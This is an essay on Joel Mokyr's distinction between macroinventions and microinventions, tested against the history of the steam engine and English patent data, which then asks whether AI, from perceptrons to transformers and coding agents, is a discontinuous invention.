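# Mokyr's macroinventions and microinventions, and whether AI is a discontinuous invention

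## What Mokyr meant by macroinventions and microinventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr introduced the terms macroinvention and microinvention in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), a history of technology. A macroinvention, such as the first working steam engine, embodies a radical new idea without clear precedent and leads to many later improvements. A microinvention, such as a better valve for that engine, is a small step that improves, adapts or streamlines a technique already in use. The distinction offers one way to ask whether artificial intelligence breaks with earlier technology or continues it.

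Mokyr wanted to know why some societies have been much more inventive than others, and why inventive societies stop. China, for example, was well ahead of Europe before 1400 and then slowed almost to a halt. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari writes in *Innovation as economic history* (2026) that the book began as a short reference survey requested by a colleague, and that it turned Mokyr from a specialist on Dutch, Belgian and Irish industrialization into a historian of invention. In 2025 he received half of the Nobel Prize in economics for identifying the conditions for sustained growth through technological progress. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical theory of growth in which new technologies displace old ones.

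### Three claims in one word

Mokyr defines both terms on page 13 of the book. Microinventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques". In a macroinvention, "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent" emerges more or less from nothing. The distinction depends on how novel the idea is, regardless of its size, profit or speed of adoption.

Mokyr makes two further claims about macroinventions. The first is that they come largely from luck and individual genius, so prices, wages and rewards do little to bring them about, whereas people arrive at microinventions through deliberate search guided by the market. The second, as the economic historian Gregory Clark (1993) summarizes it in *Economic growth in history and in theory*, is that a macroinvention makes many new microinventions possible.

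The word "macroinvention" carries three claims: the invention is new in kind, it arrives mostly by chance, and it starts a stream of improvements. An invention can meet one of these without meeting the others. Mokyr (1999), in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calls hot-air and hydrogen ballooning the most paradigmatic macroinvention because it broke the hold of gravity for the first time in history. Balloons were clearly new in kind, but they changed very little about how anyone earned a living, and they look weak as the start of a long and profitable line of improvements.

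Chance is the slipperiest of the three. Clark tells the story of float glass, a process that made the fortune of the British firm Pilkington. The firm had hired a young engineer, Alastair Pilkington, who was no relation, because his surname caught the family's attention. Knowing little about glass, he spent most of the research budget on an idea that a trained glassmaker might have dropped, and after many setbacks it worked. Luck put him there, but the firm then paid for years of directed research, and it is not obvious how one would divide the credit. Nor does Mokyr think that luck falls evenly. He finds clusters of macroinventions in the late Middle Ages and again in the Industrial Revolution, and infers that some societies are more receptive than others. Clark complains that Mokyr never measures what makes a society receptive, which leaves the claim hard to refute. (Nuvolari and two colleagues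 later tested it on English patents.)

Nuvolari compares Mokyr's distinction to Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers mostly solve puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm, and only rarely replace it. Microinventions correspond to work within the framework, where engineers agree on what the problems are and what would count as an improvement. A macroinvention gives them a different framework.

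### The model from biology

Mokyr borrowed his account of how the two kinds of invention fit together from the study of evolution. In his account, techniques evolve, a technique being a set of instructions for making or doing something. People copy techniques from one another and sometimes change them. More variants arise than anyone can use, and users choose among them.

In the standard Darwinian account, species change through small steps that accumulate slowly. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972 that the fossil record shows a different pattern, in which species stay much the same for very long periods and new ones appear in geologically brief bursts. They called this punctuated equilibrium, and Mokyr used the phrase in the title of a companion article, *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress* (1990). He took another term, the "hopeful monster",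 from the earlier geneticist Richard Goldschmidt. A hopeful monster is a creature that one large mutation has made so unlike its parents that it will almost certainly die. Very occasionally, though, such a creature may suit a new way of life and found a new line.

Eldredge and Gould's theory differs from Goldschmidt's because their bursts can last for thousands of generations and need no giant mutation. Goldschmidt's theory does need one, and most biologists rejected it. An invention without clear parentage is closer to Goldschmidt's monster. Technology need not change the way animals do, so this resemblance to a rejected theory is not much of a problem for Mokyr. In *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (1998), he also treats whether technology moves by leaps as an open question, parallel to the debate over whether the Industrial Revolution was a real discontinuity.

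The analogy does explain why each kind of invention needs the other. Small improvements run into diminishing returns, which *Technology Creativity as the Lever of Economic Progress*, an online summary of the book by Theories About Engineering, describes as central to the book's argument. In the 1750s, for example, the English engineer John Smeaton found by experiment that an overshot water wheel, which water fills from above, captured about two thirds of the available energy. Even a perfect wheel could therefore deliver only about 50% more power from the same stream. Anyone who wanted much more needed another river or a new way of producing power. Mokyr makes a similar point about societies in *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation* (2008), arguing that skilled artisans, left to themselves, improve what they have for a while and then settle into a technological equilibrium.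 Many societies in southern and eastern Asia had superb craftsmen but nearly static techniques.

A radical idea is not enough on its own either. It usually begins as a device that works badly, and it remains a curiosity unless people can build it accurately, repair it and adapt it to real jobs. Mokyr attributes Britain's advantage to these skills. In lecture slides titled *Cultural Evolution, Innovation, and the Beginning of Modern Economic Growth* (2008), he notes that eighteenth-century Britain was a net importer of inventions and a net exporter of skilled mechanics. A Swiss visitor, César de Saussure, wrote in 1727 that English workmen were not inventive but excelled at finishing what the French and Germans had invented. On this view, Britain became the first country to industrialize through its microinventions.

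### The steam engine, step by step

Steam power includes both kinds of invention and shows how hard it can be to distinguish them.

The steam engine began with the seventeenth-century discovery, by Evangelista Torricelli, Otto von Guericke and others, that the atmosphere has weight and presses on everything beneath it. Steam shrinks enormously when it turns back into water, so condensing it in a closed cylinder leaves a near-vacuum, and the atmosphere then pushes a piston into the cylinder. In 1690 the French physicist Denis Papin described a small apparatus that worked this way.

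Meanwhile, English mines were flooding. Nuvolari's *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (2004) reports one historian's estimate that England's mine pumps were then a century or more behind the best in Europe. In 1698 Thomas Savery patented a steam pump without a piston to drain the mines. Steam filled a vessel, cold water on the outside condensed it, and the resulting vacuum drew water up from below. Fresh steam then forced that water up a second pipe. Suction could lift water less than about thirty feet, and pushing it much higher required more pressure than the boilers of the day could safely hold.

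Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built the first successful engine with a piston near Dudley in the English Midlands in 1712. A wooden beam rocked on a pivot, with the piston hanging from one end and the pump from the other. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) describes the cycle. The weight of the pump gear pulled its end of the beam down and the piston up, and low-pressure steam filled the cylinder beneath the piston. A valve then shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder condensed the steam inside. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, which raised the pump end of the beam and lifted a load of water. The spent water drained from the cylinder, the steam valve opened, and the cycle began again. The moving beam worked the valves, so the engine ran by itself.

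Newcomen's engine wasted a lot of fuel because every stroke chilled the cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to reheat it before doing any useful work. In the 1760s, ordinary engines of this type burned roughly 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for one hour, which was tolerable at a coal mine but ruinously expensive almost anywhere else.

Smeaton then improved the engine with the method he had used on the water wheel, varying one dimension at a time, measuring the result and keeping the best proportions. By 1772 he had an engine that burned about 18 pounds. It is a pure case of microinvention because it contained no new principle.

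James Watt found a way to avoid the waste of heating and cooling the cylinder at every stroke. His idea, which he patented in 1769, was to condense the steam in a separate vessel connected to the cylinder by a pipe, so that the cylinder could stay hot and the condenser cold. The engines that he and his partner Matthew Boulton sold from 1776 burned about 9 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. The economist Walt Rostow, whom Nuvolari quotes, put the saving at perhaps half. That is right if the comparison is with Smeaton's best engine, but the saving was roughly two thirds compared with the ordinary engines of the 1760s.

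The last stage took place in Cornwall, where the copper and tin mines had no local coal and paid heavily to ship it in. After Watt's patent lapsed in 1800, Richard Trevithick, Arthur Woolf and other engineers there began using high-pressure steam. They let it into the cylinder for only part of the stroke, let it expand to push the piston the rest of the way, and then condensed it. From 1811 a monthly bulletin, Lean's Engine Reporter, published the performance of engines across the district, so engineers could see which designs worked best. By about 1840 a typical good Cornish engine burned about 3 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and the very best burned less than 2.

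Fuel use fell about tenfold from Newcomen's engine to the Cornish engines. Watt's famous improvement accounts for a factor of two, and the Cornish stage, which is little known outside the history of engineering, accounts for a factor of about three.

Two of Mokyr's three claims fit the steam engine well. A stream of improvements followed the first engine, and incentives shaped them much as he says, since the engineers who paid most for coal saved most of it. The role of luck at the start is less clear, because flooded mines gave inventors a strong reason to look for a pump. Mokyr is wary of explaining inventions by need. In his 2008 essay on innovation he calls the proverb about necessity and invention "simultaneously a platitude and a falsehood", and points out that modern Western society is too rich to feel much pressing need yet invents far more than the eighteenth century did. That shows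 invention can happen without need, but need may still have mattered in Newcomen's case. It explains why English mine owners bought his engine better than it explains why an ironmonger from Devon devised it. Watt's invention is harder to classify. His patent was for a method of lessening the consumption of steam and fuel in existing engines, which sounds like a microinvention, yet nobody had separated the condenser from the cylinder before.

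### What Mokyr changed later

In his later work, Mokyr is less inclined to describe inventions as ideas that come from nowhere. He traces particular inventions through several steps and several people. The steam engine depended on the physics of air pressure, which Newcomen learned indirectly from scholars he never met. Henry Cort's 1784 method of refining iron combined a type of furnace already familiar from glassmaking with grooved rollers that a Swedish engineer had pioneered, and at least three other ironmasters had tried something similar. Even the balloon was not possible until chemists isolated hydrogen in 1766. In *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (2016), a revised version of his evolutionary paper, Mokyr also allows that innovation is in some sense directed and not purely random, and that perceived needs affect which ideas occur to people.

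The larger change concerns what keeps improvement going. If macroinventions start streams of microinventions, why did earlier macroinventions not start an industrial revolution? The fifteenth century had a cluster of them, including movable type, cast iron and better ships, but growth still faded. Mokyr's answer in the 1999 essay depends on "useful knowledge", his term for what a society knows about nature and about techniques that can serve production, including both science and the working knowledge of carpenters, farmers and sailors.

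People use some techniques knowing little more than that they work. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccination of 1796 saved enormous numbers of lives, but nobody could say why it worked, so nobody could extend the method to another disease until germ theory arrived much later in the nineteenth century. When people understand a technique, they can tell which changes are worth trying and adapt it to new uses. Techniques can also lead to new scientific knowledge. Puzzles about heat in steam engines led to thermodynamics, which in turn helped engineers build better engines.

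*The Lever of Riches* argues that improvements eventually stop without another radical idea. Mokyr later argued that they stop when people can't explain why their techniques work, and that lasting growth began when Europeans, from the late seventeenth century on, routinely collected, tested and shared useful knowledge. Robert Allen's rival account emphasizes Britain's high wages and cheap coal.

### Three senses of "discontinuous"

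People who call an invention discontinuous may mean any of three things, and steam pulls them apart.

A break in design is a discontinuity in the idea behind a device, which works on a principle not used before. Mokyr defines macroinventions by this kind of break, and Newcomen's engine of 1712 is an example.

A jump in performance is a discontinuity in a measured trend, a result far above what past progress predicted. Whether a result counts as a jump depends on which trend it is compared with. Watt's engine looks like a leap compared with the ordinary engines of the 1760s, but Smeaton had cut fuel use by two fifths only a few years earlier. If the trend includes Smeaton's engine, Watt's is the second large saving in quick succession.

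A break in growth is a discontinuity in the economy, a lasting change in the rate at which output or productivity grows. The Industrial Revolution eventually brought one. According to Mokyr's *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* (2005), growth of 0.15 to 0.20 percent a year, with frequent setbacks, gave way to steadier growth of 1.5 percent or more, which was fully under way after 1815.

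Steam power spread slowly. In 1760, nearly fifty years after Newcomen's first engine, steam supplied about 6 percent of the power in British mining and manufacturing, while water wheels supplied 82 percent. Steam's share rose to 21 percent in 1800 and 47 percent in 1830. It overtook water only after 1830, and reached 90 percent by 1870. Nuvolari, who gives these estimates in his study of steam power, dates its general use to the 1840s, about 130 years after Newcomen's engine broke with earlier designs.

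## Economic historians' objections and the test on English patents

Economic historians have argued most about Mokyr's claim that macroinventions come largely by chance. Robert Allen took the opposite view in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), explaining Britain's great machines by the prices of labour and energy.

### Wages, markets and luck

Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, summarize Allen's reasoning. The new machines replaced labour, which was expensive in Britain, with capital and energy. A technique that needs far less labour than any in use is also very different from anything people know how to build, so developing a working prototype takes costly experiments. Inventors and their backers will pay for those experiments only if they expect a good return, and high wages gave them reason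 to expect one. Allen keeps Mokyr's two terms but defines a macroinvention as one that greatly changes the mix of labour, capital and energy. In the terms of an online essay, *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came*, Mokyr explains the supply of inventions and Allen explains the demand for them.

Some of the objections predate Allen's book. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts wrote in 1995 that the search for social and economic causes of macroinventions is "likely to be a fruitless pursuit". Because Britain industrialized first, historians look for whatever set it apart and call that the cause, when a few lucky inventions might have made the difference. In 1997 Patrick O'Brien used the life of Edmund Cartwright, the clergyman who invented the power loom, to argue that no broad economic, social or cultural force explains what such people did. But one life is thin evidence,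 because high wages could increase the number of people who try to build a machine without determining which of them succeeds.

In the podcast interview *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), Mokyr argued that British wages were high because British workers were more productive. British soldiers were on average two inches taller than French ones, which he attributed to better living conditions in childhood, and a competitive market in apprenticeships trained better craftsmen than the continental guilds did. If he is right, much of the incentive Allen describes disappears, because an employer who pays a third more and gets a third more work has no extra reason to buy a machine. But height is only indirect evidence of productivity, and Allen's argument depends on the cost of labour per unit of output. Mokyr has long doubted that high wages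 encouraged industrialization. According to Nuvolari, he argued in his doctoral thesis that low wages had helped Belgium to industrialize ahead of the Netherlands by encouraging investment.

In the same interview, Mokyr points out that the Romans never made spectacles. Upper-class Romans could read, had glass, and needed reading glasses in middle age. Seneca even noticed that a glass of water magnified whatever lay behind it. This is evidence against the idea that need is enough to produce an invention, but Allen makes the narrower claim that people pay to develop an idea when they expect to profit from it.

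In *Schemes of Practical Utility*, Khan and Sokoloff (1993) took 160 American "great inventors" from biographical dictionaries and histories of technology, each credited with at least one important invention between 1790 and 1846, and traced their patents through 1865. The patents rose in booms and stagnated in slumps, much as ordinary patents did, and came disproportionately from places with cheap transport to large markets. If genius or luck had driven these inventors, one would expect their patents to be scattered over time and place. Between 1790 and 1825, southern New England had about 12 percent of the population and produced 43 percent of the great inventors' patents. During the Civil War, a third of the 41 inventors still active worked on military inventions, among them Richard Gatling, who had previously specialized in farm machinery.

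Mokyr (2011), in *Ken Sokoloff and the Economic History of Technology*, accepts much of this picture for the United States. He adds that American invention in the period consisted mostly of mechanical devices and incremental microinventions, while the scientists whose work later inventors built on, such as Faraday, Ampère and Liebig, were in Europe. If he is right, Khan and Sokoloff measured microinventions made by famous people. Their method gives this some support, because they counted all 1,178 patents that the inventors took out, about eight for each patentee, and most of those can hardly have been breakthroughs. William Crompton, one of their examples, corrected two defects in existing looms. But Mokyr's answer can't be tested if an invention counts as a microinvention because it followed the market, since no evidence could then show a macroinvention responding to incentives.

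Part of the dispute is about where an invention begins and ends. Crafts noted in 2011 that Allen and Mokyr have different phases in mind. Nuvolari and colleagues distinguish three: the idea, the investment that turns it into a working prototype, and the later improvements. Mokyr's macroinvention is mostly the idea, such as the separate condenser James Watt thought of on a Sunday walk in May 1765. Allen's also includes the work on the prototype, and Watt needed more than ten years of experiments to get a satisfactory engine.

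### Whether anything lacks a precedent

Some theorists leave no room for an idea without a precedent. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, assume that people make every new good by modifying an existing good or combining several. An aeroplane, in their example, is a glider plus an internal combustion engine. They describe the growth in the number of goods with one equation:

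M(t+1) − M(t) = P × [α₁C(M,1) + α₂C(M,2) + α₃C(M,3) + α₄C(M,4)]

M is the number of distinct goods at time t, and C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. P times αᵢ is the chance that a given combination of i goods yields a new good worth making. These chances are small, do not rise with the number of goods combined, and stay constant over time.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Fifty goods make 1,225 pairs and 230,300 sets of four. A hundred goods make 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four, seventeen times as many. So the number of goods grows slowly for a very long time and then explodes. Koppl and colleagues identify the Industrial Revolution with this explosion. They regard it as certain to happen eventually and its arrival in England as largely accidental. If they are right, an economy's growth can break from its past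 trend without any invention whose design breaks from earlier ones.

In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, the economist Arthur Diamond (2026) defends leaps and mainly criticizes a longer 2023 version of the model, but much of his criticism applies to both versions. He objects that the model's proponents chose the numbers to produce the curve. They set P at about 0.0006 and allow no combination of more than four goods, although even a pencil has at least five components. Koppl and colleagues say they calibrated the model to world output since AD 1, so its good fit is weak evidence that inventions arise this way.

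Diamond also points out that China in the year 1000 had more techniques to combine than England and far more people, and that North and South Korea started from the same techniques in 1945. The 2018 paper partly answers this by acknowledging that rulers who seize other people's goods lower P, which would help explain why the two Koreas diverged. But this also means that institutions affect when and where growth takes off, even if they can't prevent it for ever.

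Diamond's positive case rests on the lives of inventors. In his account, the coaches of an early train looked like stagecoaches, but the locomotive was new, and he credits George Stephenson's years of practical work on engines. Wilbur Wright studied how birds flew and spent his summers at Kitty Hawk on experiments he had planned over the winter. Both men had a goal and could have given up. These stories are good evidence that progress depends on particular people, but much weaker evidence that their inventions had no precedent, since Richard Trevithick had run a steam locomotive on rails in 1804, ten years before Stephenson built his first.

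Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, raise a puzzle that gives Mokyr a better defence. The number of possible combinations is astronomical, so people need some way to find the useful ones. According to Diamond, their answer is that a theory makes some combinations stand out. Boilers, cylinders and pistons all existed before Newcomen, and the physics of air pressure gave people a reason to put them together. Even if every invention combines existing parts, some may work on a principle that nobody had used before.

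### Who gets the label

Historians then have to decide, after the fact, which step in a long development introduced the new principle. In gas lighting, Mokyr classes the "thermolamp" that Philippe Lebon patented in France as the macroinvention, and the later work of William Murdock and Samuel Clegg in Britain as microinventions. Nuvolari and colleagues doubt that gas lighting had a single founding invention, because it was a system of several components. Two of Clegg's patents, one for a gasometer, rank among the top hundred in their study.

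Cartwright's power loom worked, but its defects greatly limited its use until Thomas Johnson and later Richard Roberts improved it. If they had failed, the idea would have been just as new, but historians might now regard the loom as a curiosity. For steam, historians could choose Savery's pump, Newcomen's engine or Watt's condenser as the macroinvention, depending on whether they give most weight to the new principle, the first practical machine or the economic effect.

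One could avoid hindsight by judging novelty alone. John Barber patented a gas turbine in the eighteenth century, and Robert Stirling later patented a hot-air engine. Both fit Mokyr's definition well, but neither had much economic effect by 1850, partly because people could not make good use of them with the technology of the time. If a macroinvention must also start a stream of improvements, no one can be sure an invention qualifies until those improvements appear. Historians can still use the category for older inventions, but calling a young technology a macroinvention is partly a forecast.

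### The patent study

When Mokyr wrote *The Lever of Riches*, he thought patent statistics for the Industrial Revolution could not separate radical inventions from minor ones. Three decades later, Nuvolari and colleagues tried to separate them using all 13,070 patents granted in England from 1700 to 1850.

They scored each patent on three counts: how often the engineering and legal literature of the time mentioned it, as indexed by the patent official Bennet Woodcroft; how many of ten modern reference books on the history of technology include the invention; and how many of nine biographical dictionaries and similar sources include the inventor. They adjusted each score for decade and industry, extracted what the three had in common, and ranked the patents by it. They classed the top 0.5 percent, about 65 patents, as macroinventions and the rest as microinventions. Using the top 1 percent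 or the top 100 instead did not change the main results.

The ranking passes some sensible checks. Patents that people fought over in court score higher than others, and perpetual motion machines score lower. The modern sources also help correct some odd results from Woodcroft's index. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733, which sped up weaving, has only one mention in the index but appears in all ten modern reference books. Jonathan Hulls's steamboat of 1736, which nobody is known to have tried out, has nine mentions but appears in none of the books.

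But the ranking measures fame rather than lack of precedent, which is what Mokyr's definition concerns. Watt's condenser comes first among all 13,070 patents, although it improved an existing engine. The word "new" appears in 23 percent of the top patents' titles and under 10 percent of the others, which is some evidence of novelty, though inventors chose the titles. The test is also partly circular, because its nine biographical sources include lists of inventors from both sides of the dispute, one by Allen and one that Mokyr compiled with Ralf Meisenzahl.

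Patent records leave out some important inventions. Nobody patented the balloon, Mokyr's prime example, or the spinning mule in Britain. Savery's patent is two years too early to be included, and Newcomen worked under it without taking out his own. Patents probably cover major inventions better than minor ones. About 60 percent of the notable inventors on Meisenzahl and Mokyr's list took out patents, whereas the economist Petra Moser estimated that inventors patented about 11 percent of innovations in general.

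To test the role of chance, Nuvolari and colleagues asked whether inventions bunched together in time, comparing two statistical models of the number of inventions per year. In a Poisson model, inventions arrive independently, so an invention this year doesn't change the chance of another next year, and the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. In a negative binomial model, the counts bunch into busy and quiet spells. Their variance is the mean × (1 + c × the mean), where c measures the clustering, and if c is zero the model reduces to the Poisson. The researchers found clear evidence against c = 0 for microinventions but no evidence against it for macroinventions. Years with unusually many microinvention patents also tended to follow one another. Microinventions rose and fell with national output, while macroinventions did not, though the researchers call this last result preliminary.

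They conclude that macroinventions fit a "time-homogeneous" Poisson process, one with a constant rate, and that this is consistent with a large role for luck. But their own estimates don't support a constant rate. The trend over time is statistically significant, and its coefficients imply that macroinventions arrived about once in forty years around 1700 and about three times in four years soon after 1800, before becoming rarer again. Some correlation between years remained with a straight-line trend and vanished only when they used a curved one. They therefore found that macroinventions did not bunch around a large, slow rise and fall. Luck alone does not explain the rise, which Allen could attribute to wages and Mokyr to the growth of useful knowledge.

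The comparison with microinventions is also weaker than it looks, because macroinventions are rare. Once the trend is removed, c for microinventions is just under 0.06. With about 86 microinventions a year, that makes the variance roughly six times the mean. Macroinventions averaged only 0.43 a year, so the same c would raise their variance just 2 or 3 percent above the mean, which is far too little to detect in 151 yearly counts. Macroinventions could therefore have clustered as strongly as microinventions and still have looked random.

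The timing of the two kinds of invention fits Mokyr's theory better. Over half of the macroinventions had appeared by 1800, but only 16 percent of the microinventions had, and the gap was wider in textiles and engines. We would expect this pattern if macroinventions start streams of improvements. But the study does not trace particular improvements back to particular macroinventions, so the pattern could also arise because patenting became much more common after 1800.

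The evidence on labour favours Allen. Of the 34 macroinventions patented between 1700 and 1799, 38 percent saved labour in practice, compared with 15 percent of patents generally. The 38 percent figure depends on a later reader's judgement of what each invention did. Only one of the 34 patentees gave saving labour as an aim, probably because inventors were reluctant to advertise it. Macroinventions saved labour more often because about half of them were machines, compared with little more than a fifth of the other patents.

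Allen had also suggested that macroinventions typically come from outsiders, people whose occupation was unrelated to the trade they changed. Nuvolari and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They found that engineers had about three times the odds of producing a macroinvention, other things being equal. Khan and Sokoloff had found something similar in the United States, where 64 percent of the great inventors' first major inventions came from men already in the industry. Having an earlier patent predicted a better patent in general, but it did not predict one in the top 0.5 percent. Nuvolari and colleagues take this as another sign of luck.

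They think Allen and Mokyr can both be right because economic incentives direct inventors to certain problems, while luck and engineering skill determine who solves them. The patents are compatible with that view but do not show that high wages were the incentive. The three acknowledge that manufacturers may have wanted machines because traditional methods could not keep up with growing demand, which would have led to the same patents.

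## Is AI a macroinvention or a stream of small improvements?

In November 2025 an interviewer asked Joel Mokyr how AI ranks against steam power and electricity. Mokyr said it would be "rash and irresponsible" of him to say how AI will change things, and compared the question to asking Newcomen how his engine would change the world (Aventine, *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI*, 2025). He did call AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. He hopes it will help people cope with climate change, public debt and ageing populations, but he doesn't expect it to bring abundance.

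A few weeks later, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he said that people take a while to recognize how revolutionary a radical invention is, and that this is probably true of AI. He bought his first IBM personal computer in the early 1980s as a convenient word processor and had no idea that he would one day watch films on it. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), he asks whether AI is the mother of all general-purpose technologies but leaves the question open. He is more confident that it is a fabulous research assistant, and as an example he includes a paragraph in praise of AI that ChatGPT wrote in under 20 seconds.

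Mokyr does not use the word "macroinvention" in either interview or in the slides. He comes close with "radical invention", but he was talking about how much AI will change people's lives, whereas his definition of a macroinvention depends on how new the idea is. Economists who think AI is something new usually call it a general-purpose technology or a method of invention (a tool or practice that makes research itself more productive). The online essay *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* applies Mokyr's work to AI differently, arguing that capability will not sustain growth without the right institutions. Anyone who asks whether AI is a macroinvention therefore has to translate other people's arguments into Mokyr's terms.

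Mokyr's comments in November 2026 make his distinction harder to apply to AI. On Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, the journalist Bethany McLean asked him what would follow if AI mainly regurgitates what humans already know. He replied that a lot of innovation recombines existing ideas, and that people can do this more easily when they have better access to those ideas. On this view, AI could matter a great deal without producing a radical idea. His reply also differs from his 1990 description of macroinventions as ideas without a clear precedent, though he said only that "a lot of" innovation is recombination, not all of it.

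### The case that AI is a macroinvention

For decades the most successful AI programs followed rules that people had written. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, diagnosed infections using rules its designers had collected from specialists. A neural network learns from examples instead. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) describes it as a program that uses adjustable weights to turn inputs into outputs, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and changes the weights to narrow the gap. Its designers can train it to tell cats from dogs by supplying thousands of labelled photographs, without writing down what a cat looks like.

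The change of principle greatly widened what the programs could do. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2025) points out that rule-based systems could already write formulaic news stories about a firm's quarterly earnings, whereas ChatGPT can write a convincing story in the style of Edgar Allan Poe. This change is the best argument for calling AI a macroinvention, because it was a break in design.

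A second argument is that nobody could have predicted AI's uses from its first versions. The same was true of steam. Newcomen's engine moved up and down, which suited pumps but not mills. According to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, the best way to run a factory with an early engine was to pump water upstream to turn a water wheel. But surprising uses are weak evidence of a new idea. The personal computer surprised Mokyr too, and it was largely a smaller and cheaper version of existing machines.

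AI has also started streams of further invention. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI meets all three tests of a general-purpose technology, and suggests that the inventions it makes possible may matter more than its direct effect on productivity. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples: assistants that work inside programming and office software, tools that connect AI models to robots, and agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can take actions such as editing files or submitting insurance claims.

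However, these tests do not show that AI lacked a precedent. Baily and his co-authors adapt their list of general-purpose technologies from earlier work, and it includes the three-masted sailing ship and lean production, which grew out of older ships and factories. The balloon, Mokyr's favourite macroinvention, would fail the tests because few industries used it.

Neural networks also give some support to Mokyr's claim about luck and individual genius. From the 1980s to the mid-2000s they had limitations that researchers could not easily fix with more data or more layers, and as Cockburn and colleagues recount, the field went in and out of fashion. The few people who kept working on it were hardly responding to market demand, though decades of stubborn academic research are not the same as luck. Once their methods worked, companies spent heavily on improving them, much as Mokyr would expect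 of microinventions.

### AI as a method of invention

Cockburn and colleagues make a stronger claim, drawn from a study of maize. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders could reuse the same way of crossing plants to produce varieties for different localities, so the method was worth far more than any single variety. Lenses are another example. They improved people's sight as spectacles, but they mattered far more in telescopes and microscopes, which opened up new fields of research.

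Cockburn and colleagues argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, could be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. A technology can be one without being the other. Software for reading brain scans transformed the study of the brain but is of little use elsewhere, while Cockburn and colleagues thought that self-driving vehicles might spread widely without changing how researchers work. Their evidence for deep learning was that research papers on learning systems shifted sharply after 2009 towards applications outside computer science. This shows that scientists were adopting the method, but not that it made them more productive. Their leading example, a company that used neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs, had not yet brought a drug to market.

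Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress in the long run but did not bring rapid productivity growth at first. He suggests that AI might be the basis of another such revolution if it makes research more productive. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, is more confident, calling AI "itself a new method of invention" because it involves new ways of coming up with ideas.

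Such a method could speed up both of Mokyr's kinds of invention. AI reduces the work of searching for microinventions. Metallurgists, for example, use machine learning to predict the properties of new alloys, so they can make and test fewer samples. Macroinventions depend more on what people know about nature. In his Nobel interview, Mokyr compares AI to the telescope and the microscope, which let scientists discover things they could not have seen otherwise. By helping scientists find an unknown effect, AI could make a new kind of machine possible. This route is slower and less certain. Newcomen's engine, which used atmospheric pressure, came 69 years after Torricelli discovered it.

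None of this requires AI to be a macroinvention, because a microinvention can also be a powerful aid to research. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister's new lens corrected the blurring and colour fringes that had spoiled earlier microscopes. It was an improvement to an instrument about two centuries old, but Mokyr credits it with letting scientists see bacteria clearly.

A method of invention may also have to keep improving just to hold the rate of progress steady. CEIBS's *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, a business school's account of a speech by Mokyr, notes that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years since 1950. At that pace, a tool that halved the cost once would only return it to its level nine years earlier.

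### The case for a stream of small improvements

The opposite case starts from the history of the technique and asks at each step whether anything came from nowhere.

Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron was a simple neural network that learned to classify inputs by adjusting its weights after each mistake. But Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of idealized nerve cells in 1943, and Alan Turing had suggested teaching a machine as one teaches a child in 1950. The perceptron was also limited to learning simple distinctions, because it had a single layer of adjustable weights.

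In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and others popularized backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. It starts from the error in the output and works backwards, calculating how much each weight contributed, so that the program can correct all the weights together. The calculation applies the chain rule from calculus, and other researchers had worked out versions of backpropagation in the 1970s.

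In 2012 a network called AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, won a photo-recognition contest by a wide margin. It combined backpropagation and a large collection of labelled pictures with graphics chips, which were developed for video games and carry out many simple calculations at once. *Nature of progress in deep learning*, an online essay, argues that it is hard to name any one thing that could have produced AlexNet ten years earlier, and that doing so would have taken an ecosystem of large organizations gradually improving the hardware and software everyone used.

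The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's language models. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. In a step called attention, it scores how relevant the other words in the passage are to each word, then mixes information from the relevant ones into that word's list. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", attention can link "it" to the trophy. The model repeats this process through many layers, then predicts the next word. Researchers had already added attention to translation programs in 2014. The 2017 design dropped the older machinery that read a sentence one word at a time, so graphics chips could process a whole passage at once during training.

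Developers then made the models much larger. OpenAI's grew from 117 million adjustable weights in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020. Further training on human preferences made them better at following instructions. In 2022, ChatGPT let people use a chat window to reach models that had previously required computer code or a specialist website. Later agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code could read and change a programmer's files, while earlier assistants had only suggested lines of code.

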